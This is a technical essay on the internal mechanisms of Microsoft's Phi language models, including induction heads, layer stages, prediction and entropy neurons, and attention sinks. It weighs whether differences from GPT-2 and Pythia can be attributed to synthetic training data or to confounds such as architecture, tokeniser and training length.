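In phi-1.5 and Pythia, the attention heads and neurons of a layer both read the residual stream as it was when the layer began. In GPT-2, the neurons come after the heads and can use their output within the same layer. A two-step mechanism that fits into one GPT-2 layer may therefore need two layers in phi-1.5, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the extra layer to synthetic data. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its input embedding, which turns each token into a vector, and its unembedding, which turns the final residual stream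 into a score for each possible next token. This could affect a count of prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, because researchers identify them by comparing a neuron's output weights with the unembedding.

Pythia is a closer match, but phi-1.5 has 768 attention heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384. If each model had 20 induction heads, they would make up 2.6% of the heads in phi-1.5 and 5.2% in Pythia-1.4B, and that difference could be mistaken for a weakness in phi-1.5.

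If the tokeniser splits a surname into three pieces instead of two, the model has to join more pieces, and its mechanism for names may look more elaborate. The vocabulary also limits which tokens a prediction neuron can promote. CodeGen's tokeniser adds tokens for runs of spaces to GPT-2's vocabulary, so phi-1.5 could have a neuron that promotes an eight-space indent as a single token, while GPT-2 could not. GPT-2 has nearly the same tokeniser as Phi but a different architecture, and Pythia is the other way round, so neither comparison holds both fixed.

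### Length of training and repetition

Phi-1.5 was trained on half as many tokens as Pythia, with a quarter as many updates, so a component that forms late could be missing for that reason alone. Biderman and colleagues released 154 saved versions of each Pythia model. A researcher could compare phi-1.5 with the version saved after about 72,000 updates, which matches its 150 billion training tokens, or with the one saved after 36,000, which matches its number of updates. No version matches both, because phi-1.5's batches were twice as large. Phi-2 and phi-4 were trained for much longer than Pythia, so a sharper mechanism in either might only reflect the extra training.

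Repeating whole documents could weaken copying, as it did in experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, but repetition within a document seems to have the opposite effect. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads of small Pythia models. The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and even meaningless strings of the same few letters. The researchers then retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters. When they ignored these samples while the heads were forming, the heads formed later or more weakly, and when they duplicated the samples, the heads formed sooner. Ignoring or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect.

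Phi's filters probably removed a lot of this kind of text, so filtering alone might delay induction heads in a Phi model. The finished model probably wouldn't have weaker heads, since the altered models in Chen and colleagues' experiments eventually reached similar scores.

### Code, filtering and the teacher

Code reuses variable names constantly, so a large share of code in the training data could strengthen copying and variable tracking. That would resemble the stronger procedural circuits that Phi's benchmark scores suggest. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained GPT-2 small from scratch on TinyStories and on four code corpora, using five random seeds for each. It compared the models' activations with brain responses to sentences and concluded that training on language rather than code brought the two closer together. TinyStories is machine-written, so a reader could easily have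 credited this difference to synthetic text.

Filtering human text can produce effects that look like those of synthetic data. If a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, found few features for footballers in phi-3, the cause might be the generated text or the filter that removed match results from the web pages. An unusual coding circuit could likewise come from the selection of human code.

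The effect of the teacher, the model that generates the text, is harder to separate from the effect of synthetic data, since all synthetic text has a teacher. GPT-3.5, for example, tends to write orderly explanations and lessons. If phi-1.5 had many features for lesson-like prose, or predicted the next word with unusual confidence, training on another teacher's text might not produce the same result. Researchers could test this by having two teachers write about the same topics and training a model on each set.

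*Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) offers related evidence from distillation, in which a small student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The researchers trained pairs of models on two corpora, BabyLM and Britannica. The BabyLM models did better on both grammar tests in every controlled comparison, whether or not the students had a teacher. The Britannica models were better at tracking entities in a text, except among students without a teacher, where BabyLM led by 1.3 points. Most of the corpus effects therefore held when the student's training method changed. But the researchers matched the total amount of training, not the number of unique tokens, so repetition could explain some of the difference. The tests also measured behaviour, which can be the same in models with different internals.

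### Instruction tuning and the text used for analysis

Microsoft's chat finetuning of phi-3-mini and phi-4 can also change their internals. If phi-3-mini has features for refusing requests, or attends strongly to the markers that separate turns in a conversation, the finetuning is the most likely cause. Pythia had no such finetuning, so it is a poor comparison for these models, and a web-trained chat model would be better.

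The test text can also create a difference between the models. Phi-1.5's training data contained little slang or untidy formatting, so on web pages some of its neurons might never fire and its predictions might be less certain. On textbooks, Pythia could be the one that looks odd. Running both models on both kinds of text would show whether the difference persists. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* describes a similar check, which counted how many words from the test sentences appeared in each training corpus. It also describes models trained on versions of TinyStories in which invented words replaced the real ones. Random tokens, as used for the prefix-matching score, largely avoid the problem.

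Finally, two models can differ by chance. Magnusson and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter models from different random seeds, and for some corpora the scores on most tasks had a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) retrained a tiny GPT-2 on three other corpora and found that the corpus affected its learning trajectory more than the random initialisation did, though the corpus's effect shrank as training went on. With only one phi-1.5 and one Pythia-1.4B, it is hard to tell how much of a difference is due to the data and how much to the seed.

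### Why a similarity is more informative than a difference

If phi-1.5 has a mechanism that researchers first found in GPT-2, that is evidence that the mechanism is general, because it appeared despite differences in architecture, the mixture of code and prose, and the source of the text. This conclusion doesn't require separating the confounds. If researchers don't find the mechanism in phi-1.5, any of these differences could be the reason, and the comparison can't show which. The method may also have missed a mechanism that is there.

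This argument holds for whether a mechanism is present, but not for how strong it is. Phi's induction heads could score the same as another model's even though its training data affected them, if repetition weakened them and code strengthened them.

Surprising similarities between models are also stronger evidence than expected ones. Heads that attend to the previous token are so useful for predicting text that finding them in Phi would add little evidence. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) attributes several mechanistic phenomena, including induction heads, to hierarchy in the process that generates the training data. If that is right, training on textbooks should produce induction heads whether a person or a model wrote the text, because textbooks are hierarchical too.

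The human text in Phi's training mixtures limits the argument further. Excluding code, phi-4 trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of human text, more than eight times Pythia's total training tokens. A mechanism could have formed from this text alone. Chen and colleagues found that induction scores in their smallest model continued to rise noticeably even when they ignored 95% of the samples in a window of training, so a small share of human text may be enough. Finding induction heads in phi-4, or in phi-2 with its unknown mixture, is therefore weak evidence about purely synthetic training. Phi-1.5 is a better test, and the fully synthetic Baguettotron is better still in this respect.

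### The control models Microsoft did not release

Phi-1.5-web-only is the closest model to a matched control for phi-1.5. The two models share an architecture, and code made up about 20% of each one's training data. Microsoft had filtered the web text, so the comparison is between generated prose and carefully selected human prose.

Phi-1.5 and phi-1.5-web-only are not perfectly matched. Li and colleagues give training token counts for phi-1.5 and the mixed variant, phi-1.5-web, but not for phi-1.5-web-only. If phi-1.5-web-only was also trained on 150 billion tokens, it made about 1.4 passes over its web text, while phi-1.5 made six over its new synthetic prose. A difference between them could still come from repetition. Li and colleagues also report only one model of each kind, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Even so, comparing this pair would remove most of the confounds in a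 comparison with Pythia. The two models' benchmark scores differ substantially, so their internals would be worth comparing.

Microsoft does not appear to have released either variant. In *Any plan to release phi-1.5 web mentioned in your paper*, a thread on phi-1.5's Hugging Face discussion page, a user asked about phi-1.5-web, the mixed model, and the developers replied that they had no plans to release it. Some users suspected that the published weights were phi-1.5-web, but one who tried to reproduce the benchmark scores got those of phi-1.5, and the developers confirmed that the weights were phi-1.5. Nobody in the thread mentioned phi-1.5-web-only. Microsoft's *Phi-1* collection on Hugging Face lists only phi-1 and phi-1.5.

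Other projects provide proper controls. Biderman and colleagues trained each size of Pythia twice with the same architecture, once on its standard corpus and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. But the second corpus was smaller, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes over the data instead of one. Magnusson and colleagues released a much larger set of 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters and three seeds. At every size below the largest, though, two of the three runs stop after a quarter of the training budget.

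The 25 corpora include one with and without code, and others with different quality filters. Researchers could use them to measure how much code or filtering alone changes a mechanism, then judge whether a difference between Phi and Pythia is larger. None of the 25 is built on generated textbooks, but researchers could add a synthetic corpus. Cosmopedia's 25 billion tokens would fill a 100-billion-token run in four passes. For a fair comparison, the web-trained model would also make four passes over 25 billion tokens of web text. One sparse-autoencoder study took a related approach, comparing models of the same lineage after retraining on generated text.

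### What it means for a mechanism to match

Even with a perfect control, researchers must still decide what counts as the same mechanism in two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats each model as a combination of an architecture, initial parameters and a training dataset, and proposes five ways a finding about one model could correspond to a finding about another. The table applies these five to induction heads in phi-1.5.

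| Correspondence | What would match | How to test it in phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads find an earlier copy of the current token and promote the token that followed it | Measure prefix matching, then disable the heads and see whether copying suffers |
| Positional | The heads sit at a similar depth | Compare the layers with those in several web-trained models |
| Developmental | The heads form after a similar number of tokens | Requires versions saved during training, which Microsoft has not released |
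| Relational | The heads rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer | Disable the previous-token head and see whether prefix matching falls |
| Configurational | The heads' weights occupy a similar region or form a similar structure | Difficult, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system |

Trott considers induction heads a promising case because earlier work supports the first four correspondences in other models. The relational correspondence is partly true by definition, since researchers define an induction circuit as an induction head working with a previous-token head.

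He tested two of the correspondences on a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token. He measured the average share of attention each head gave to that token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which had 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, and slightly earlier in larger models. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in one layer for some seeds and in a neighbouring layer for others.

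Trott measured where the heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the output. But his results are a clear reason for caution when comparing the positions of heads across models. If phi-1.5's induction heads were a layer or two away from Pythia's, the random seed could be the reason, so the difference would be almost no evidence about synthetic data.

Two heads that do the same job are arguably the same for most purposes. Trott agrees that this functional correspondence is probably the only strictly necessary kind, but argues that the other kinds show how deep the similarity goes. For Phi, a functional match would establish that the same kind of mechanism is present. It wouldn't justify reusing a tool built for a particular GPT-2 head, because the tool also needs the head to be in the same place and to write its output in the same form.

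### How much circuits vary on one web corpus

A researcher also needs to know how much mechanisms vary when the training text stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide a baseline from Pythia. They tracked performance on four simple tasks in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion:

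- Indirect object identification: completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- Greater-than: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- Gendered pronouns: choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a named person
- Subject-verb agreement: following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is"

At many points in training, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the model received activations from an altered prompt.

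Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy a name such as "Mary" to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion.

The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head acquired its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. A head that predicts the next item in a sequence weakened late in training, just as another took over its role. The model's performance hardly changed.

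For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the steps of the algorithm changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect the repeated "John", and a second group of heads uses this to steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name-mover heads then copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score for "John". These steps stayed stable through the rest of training and were broadly the same in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

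If Phi behaves like another Pythia model, its circuits should carry out the same steps with different attention heads, and perhaps more or fewer of them. But Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they studied share one architecture and one web corpus, so their results cannot show whether circuits stay the same when the training data changes. The tasks are also easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

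Comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia suggests how much can differ between models without synthetic data. In the original study of indirect object identification, copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong one. Both models learned from human text, so if these heads behaved differently in Phi as well, synthetic data would be one of many possible causes.

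## Layer stages and next-token neurons in Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks, using only Pythia models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) included Phi and asked the coarser question of whether layers at a given depth do the same kind of work in every model family. They proposed four stages, from joining tokens into words to sharpening the final prediction. Phi-1, phi-1.5 and phi-2 appear to go through these stages in the same order as GPT-2 and Pythia. But the later Phi models have several times as many neurons that mainly raise or lower the scores of a few tokens. Synthetic data is one possible reason, but nobody has yet separated its effect from those of other possible causes.

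The 2024 version of the paper covered 11 models (four GPT-2, four Pythia and three Phi). A June 2025 revision added three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.2 models, bringing the total to 16, with sizes from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The revised abstract describes the four stages as a "framework". The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls them a hypothesis, which is the better word because much of the evidence is correlational.

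### Deleting, swapping and pruning layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can skip one layer and run the rest as usual. Lad and colleagues skipped each layer of the GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn. In a second experiment they swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 11 before layer 10. They tested the altered models on a million tokens from the Pile, the public and mostly human-written corpus on which Pythia was trained, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model.

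The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, without retraining. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer made every model fail, spreading its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

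The paper describes these experiments only for GPT-2 and Pythia, so the headline figure is not evidence about Phi. The 2024 pruning study *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* did include Phi-2. Lad and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that removing a significant share of a model's components can reduce its accuracy only slightly.

Whether a layer counts as redundant also depends on the test, as Garcia (2026) argues in *No Free Swap*. In a *replacement* test, layer 10, for example, is overwritten with a copy of layer 11, so layer 11's computation runs twice and layer 10's is lost. In an *interchange* test, the two layers swap positions and both still run, as in Lad and colleagues' experiments. Garcia measures how much each change shifts the model's next-token probabilities, and treats deletion as a separate test.

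In GPT-2 Medium, replacement and interchange lead to similar conclusions. Replacing one neighbour with the other had little effect for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, and the exception was the first pair, which fits the damage that Lad and colleagues saw there. (Garcia is inconsistent about the last layer, which supposedly belongs to one of the 22 harmless pairs but also changes the predictions a lot in every pair.)

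The tests give different results in Qwen3-8B. When Garcia used interchange to choose one layer to delete, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 2.5%, compared with 9.6% when the choice was based on how similar the layers' activations were. With three layers deleted, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%. Choosing layers by replacement was several times more harmful than choosing them by interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange and replacement led to about equally good choices.

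Lad and colleagues also used the similarity of activations to argue that neighbouring layers form blocks. Garcia's results for Qwen suggest that layers with similar activations may still compute different things. Garcia also found that the gap between the results of replacement and interchange tests grew as Pythia trained. If someone found more redundancy in Phi-2 than in Pythia, the difference could come from the choice of test or the length of training.

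Even web-trained models of similar size differ in this respect. Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, the attention heads of neighbouring layers did increasingly similar work, while in Pythia-1.4B they became more distinct and more sensitive to their position in the network. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 XL, which has twice as many layers, can refine its prediction in smaller, more repetitive steps.

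### The four stages

| Stage | Depth | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | first few layers | joining tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and losing the first layer ruins the model |
| Feature engineering | up to about the midpoint | working out what the words mean in context | a simple classifier reads word meaning best from the middle layers |
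| Prediction ensembling | from about the midpoint | turning meaning into candidates for the next token | prediction neurons appear, and provisional predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | roughly the last tenth | removing unlikely candidates | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and confidence rises |

The boundaries between stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that one layer can contribute to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

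**Detokenisation.** A tokeniser may split a word such as "shenanigans" into several pieces, which the model has to join before it can use the word. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gives to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preceding tokens, and found that the early layers strongly favour the nearest ones. They also compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In Pythia-2.8B, one early attention head moved information from the word's earlier pieces to its last, attending most strongly to the first piece, but did not do this in the other sequences.

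They explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding, which depends only on the current token. Strictly, only the first layer's neurons depend on the current token alone, and only in models where attention and neurons run in parallel, because the first layer's attention heads can already read earlier tokens. The deletion experiment and the word-joining head both come from other model families, so the first stage has the least direct evidence in Phi.

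**Feature engineering.** To find where a model represents meaning, the team used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and another about a robbery. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to decide from the word's activations whether it had the same meaning in both sentences. In every family, including Phi, accuracy rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The effect was small, with accuracy between roughly 52% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

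These middle layers do not yet predict the next token well. The *logit lens* multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last, to get a provisional prediction. Through the first half of the models, including the three Phi models, this prediction remained spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues write that its divergence from the final prediction is low at this point, but that must be a slip, since they then report that the divergence falls steadily from about the midpoint.

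**Prediction ensembling.** Prediction neurons become common in the second half of the model, and their share peaks at about 85% of its depth. Lad and colleagues suggest that they work as an ensemble, with many neurons each contributing a rough estimate of the next token. To test this in GPT-2 XL, they trained classifiers to predict whether the last token of a 24-token passage ends in "-ing", using the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the token before it. Among single neurons, suppression neurons did best, about as well as the model's own prediction, but groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron.

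The neurons therefore hold complementary information about the suffix. A separately trained classifier can combine that information even if the model does not, so this is only indirect evidence that the neurons act as an ensemble. Lad and colleagues do not report the same test on Phi.

In the final layers, during the stage called residual sharpening, the share of prediction neurons falls and the share of suppression neurons rises sharply. The neurons' combined output also grows in all 16 models. To test whether late layers sharpen the prediction, the researchers ran each layer in a short block twice (for example, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7). Repeating a five-layer block from the second half of the model made its predictions more confident. Qwen 2.5 models also scored higher on HellaSwag when the repeated layers were about 80% to 90% of the way through the model.

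The team ran the repetition experiment on all three Phi models, so it is the paper's best causal evidence that Phi's late layers behave like those of other families. The other measurements on Phi are descriptive.

The architecture explains part of the shared order. A model has to combine the pieces of a word before it can use the word's meaning, and neurons close to the output have the most direct influence on the next-token scores. Prediction neurons should therefore appear late in almost any model. The architecture gives much less reason to expect a switch from prediction to suppression near the end, so that similarity is more informative. Phi-1.5 also shows this switch, although another model generated nearly all the ordinary English in its training data.

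### Finding prediction and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues took their method from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). When a neuron fires, it adds its output weights, a fixed vector **w**, to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Multiplying **w** by the unembedding matrix *U* gives one number for each token in the vocabulary:

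**v** = *U***w**

Each entry of **v** is approximately the change in that token's score when the neuron fires with a strength of 1. Most neurons change many scores a little. A prediction neuron leaves most scores almost alone and raises a few a lot, while a suppression neuron lowers a few a lot. Two statistics pick these neurons out. If *μ* is the mean of the entries of **v** and *σ* is their standard deviation, then

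skew = average of (*v* − *μ*)³ ÷ *σ*³

kurtosis = average of (*v* − *μ*)⁴ ÷ *σ*⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie far from the rest; for a bell curve it is 3. Skew is positive if the outlying entries are above the rest and negative if they are below. High kurtosis marks a prediction neuron when the skew is positive and a suppression neuron when it is negative.

The table describes a hypothetical model with a six-token vocabulary and a two-dimensional residual stream. It gives each token's row of the unembedding and the effect of three neurons, whose output weights are in the column headings.

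| Token | Row of *U* | Neuron A (2, 1) | Neuron B (−2, −1) | Neuron C (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | (3, 0) | 6 | −6 | 3 |
| the | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| ran | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| blue | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| ( | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Skew** | | 1.54 | −1.54 | 0.24 |
| **Kurtosis** | | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.52 |

Neuron A's effect on "1970" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. Its six effects have a mean of 1 and differ from it by 5, −1, 0, −2, −1 and −1. The squares of these differences average 5.33 and the fourth powers average 107.3, which gives a kurtosis of 107.3 ÷ 5.33² = 3.77. Neuron C's effects have the same variance, 5.33, but they are spread over the vocabulary, so its kurtosis is much lower. A is a prediction neuron for "1970", B is the matching suppression neuron and C is neither.

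Kurtosis can't exceed 4.2 with six tokens, but it can be thousands of times higher with a real vocabulary of about 50,000. Gurnee and colleagues used a cut-off of 10 in one of their analyses. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a neuron that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

Oddly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token really does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they fire when a year, say, is plausible but not certain, and so restrain the neurons that predict one. (Entropy neurons, which they also describe, would escape this search because they have little direct effect on any token's score.)

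Individual neurons rarely recur from one model to the next, even when only the random seed differs. Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens to find neurons that fired on the same text in each copy. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed their test. In the later layers, almost all of those were prediction neurons or closely related types. A researcher can therefore expect to find prediction neurons in Phi, but they will rarely match specific neurons in another model.

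The method captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in a middle layer also affects every later layer, and those layers may cancel its direct effect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open-source models examined. A neuron can look like a strong predictor by this method and still have little influence on the final prediction.

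### Why the later Phi models have so many

In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report that these densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. If the ratios apply to both kinds, about 2% to 3% of GPT-2's neurons and 2% to 5% of Pythia's are prediction neurons. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models. These figures are presumably for the layers where the neurons are most common, since the densities vary with depth.

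These ratios may exaggerate the underlying difference. Each density is the share of neurons beyond a cut-off that Lad and colleagues do not state. If a model's kurtosis values followed a bell curve, raising them all by less than one standard deviation could lift the share above the cut-off from 3% to 15%. Comparing the full distributions would be more informative than comparing these shares.

It is also unclear what the extra neurons do. Lad and colleagues connect the density of prediction neurons with how quickly the provisional prediction approaches the final one. This fits the Phi family, where phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons and converges more gradually. But the relationship doesn't hold across families, because GPT-2 and the later Phi models both converge more steeply than Pythia, although GPT-2 has only a fraction of Phi's density.

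#### Explanations that fail

The choice of test text can't have caused the difference in prediction-neuron density, because counting these neurons requires only the model's weights. The test text, the Pile, may have affected the provisional predictions, especially phi-1's, because it is less like Phi's training data than like Pythia's or GPT-2's.

The arrangement of attention and neurons within each layer doesn't explain Phi's high density either. GPT-2 runs them one after the other and Pythia runs them in parallel, but both have low densities, so neither arrangement seems to produce a high one. Lad and colleagues describe Phi as sequential, but Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1 as parallel. Lad and colleagues' mistake does not affect their counts. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while Pythia uses two, so sharing the matrix doesn't seem to explain the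 difference either.

A different random seed is also unlikely to explain the fivefold increase in density. Gurnee and colleagues found that the rise of prediction neurons and the late switch to suppression neurons were remarkably consistent across five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different seeds.

#### Rarely used tokens

High kurtosis could also be an artefact of the vocabulary, which is harder to rule out. A model learns a token's row of the unembedding mainly from text in which that token appears. For tokens that almost never appear, training does little except push all their scores down, so their rows can end up close to one another and far from the rest. A neuron whose output weights happen to point in the direction of those rows would change all these scores at once and have high kurtosis, even though it predicts nothing useful.

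Phi could be especially prone to this because its tokeniser extends GPT-2's, which came from web text. Some of the tokens will be fragments of usernames, web addresses and other strings that textbooks and Python exercises seldom contain. A few tokens that rarely appeared in training would be enough to push a neuron's kurtosis above the cut-off of 10. In a vocabulary of 50,000, if a neuron's effects followed a bell curve except for 100 tokens ten standard deviations away, its kurtosis would be about 16.

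This is a suggestion, and there seems to be no published test of it on Phi. Phi-1 is evidence against it. That model uses the same tokeniser as phi-1.5 and trained mostly on Python, so it should have at least as many neglected tokens, yet it has fewer prediction neurons. However, phi-1 also trained on about a third as many tokens, so its neglected rows had less time to drift away.

A researcher could settle the matter by recounting the neurons without the rarest tokens. Another check would be to use the measure Gurnee and colleagues used in their counts, the cosine between a neuron's output weights and each token's row. The cosine ignores row length, but rows of unusual length can distort the plain product that Lad and colleagues describe.

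#### What is left for synthetic data

The comparison between phi-1 and phi-1.5 is the most suggestive of an effect from synthetic data. The architecture and tokeniser stayed the same, the synthetic share of pretraining text rose from at most 14% to 78%, and prediction neurons became more common. This is perhaps because a teacher model's prose is easier to predict than human prose, so training on it might favour neurons that strongly raise the probability of a few tokens. But phi-1.5 also trained for three times as long, and the new text was mostly prose, whereas the old text was mostly code.

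Training length can't be the whole explanation if phi-1.5 is one of the dense models, because Pythia trained on twice as many tokens. But the paper's text gives no separate figure for phi-1.5. Phi-2 is weaker evidence, since the synthetic share of its training data is unknown and it may have inherited some of phi-1.5's neurons. Training settings could also matter. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may favor spreading one job over several similar neurons.

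Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causes of differences between models. Their revision includes Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, but the passage on density still compares Phi only with GPT-2 and Pythia, which are old models. The chart scales for Qwen and Llama run up to 15%, so these models may be considerably denser than GPT-2. If so, Phi's high density could be a product of recent training methods in general, though Qwen and Llama may also have been trained on some synthetic text.

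Cosmo-1B would be a more useful addition, because it is about as synthetic as phi-1.5 but comes from a different developer. If it had a density of next-token neurons similar to Phi's and a web-trained model of the same design did not, synthetic text would become the leading explanation. Pythia's saved checkpoints could show how the density changes during training. Both counts need only published weights. Testing whether the extra neurons matter would require disabling them in phi-1.5 and comparing the effect on its predictions with the effect of disabling the same number of ordinary neurons in the same layers.

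## Confidence neurons, massive activations and attention sinks in Phi-2 and Phi-3

A count of prediction and suppression neurons misses any neuron that changes all the next-token scores at once. Phi-2 has such neurons, called entropy neurons, and they work much like those in GPT-2 and Llama-2. Phi-2 and Phi-3 also have massive activations (a few enormous values in the residual stream) and attention sinks (tokens that receive much attention although they carry little relevant information). These similarities suggest that existing methods will work on Phi. They are weaker evidence that synthetic data leaves a model's internals unchanged, because design choices that Phi shares with most web-trained models explain much of the similarity.

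### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

Just before the unembedding, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream. GPT-2, Pythia and phi-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama-2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so it hardly changes any score directly. But it makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation step divides by a larger number and shrinks the part that the unembedding does use. All the scores shrink in proportion, and the probabilities become more even.

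Suppose the useful part has a length of 3 and the neuron adds 5.2 at right angles to it. The whole vector now has a length of √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6, so the divisor doubles and the scores halve. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 4 and 2, the probability of the top token changes as follows:

before: e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88

after: e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73

The model is less confident, but the same token still ranks first.

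Gurnee and colleagues had identified these neurons in GPT-2 by their large output weights and small direct effect on the scores. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably does something useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used two measurements to work out the mechanism.

One is the *null-space fraction*, *ρ*. A standard decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the scores. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th. The weakest directions form an effective null space, and *ρ* is the share of a neuron's output that falls within it:

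*ρ* = length of the part of **w** inside the null space ÷ length of **w**

where **w** is the neuron's vector of output weights. For phi-2, Stolfo and colleagues counted the weakest 1% of directions as the null space, or about 26 of 2,560. A vector pointing in a random direction would have a *ρ* of about 0.1, so a value near 1 is far from chance.

The other measurement tests whether the effect really passes through the normalisation. The total effect (TE) is the average change in the model's loss, up or down, when researchers fix the neuron's activation at its mean. The direct effect (DE) is the same average when they also hold the divisor at its original value. The share that passes through the normalisation is then

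1 − DE/TE

If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, the share is 0.8. A neuron with little effect could also have a high share, so the team separately measured how much disabling each neuron changed the model's confidence. In GPT-2 Small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect for some of the entropy neurons but made no significant difference for the random ones.

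These neurons reduce the loss when the model is confidently wrong, but increase it slightly when the model's top prediction is right. In one web passage, GPT-2 Small incorrectly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence. Its strongest entropy neuron fires at that point and reduces the loss.

The same neuron is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy and, during the copy, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally repeated phrases. Forcing the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron depends partly on induction heads. If repeated training text had weakened the induction heads in a Phi model, its entropy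 neurons might respond less to repetition too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Entropy neurons in phi-2

Stolfo and colleagues describe their results for the other models they tested, including phi-2, as broadly consistent with those for GPT-2 Small. For each neuron in phi-2's final layer, they plot the null-space fraction against the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation. As in the other models, some neurons write mostly into the null space. In phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect passes through the normalisation, roughly the same as in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B, compared with 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

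It would be a mistake to attribute the twofold difference between phi-2 and Pythia to synthetic data, because when GPT-2 and Llama-2 are added to the comparison, models trained on human text fall on both sides of the gap.

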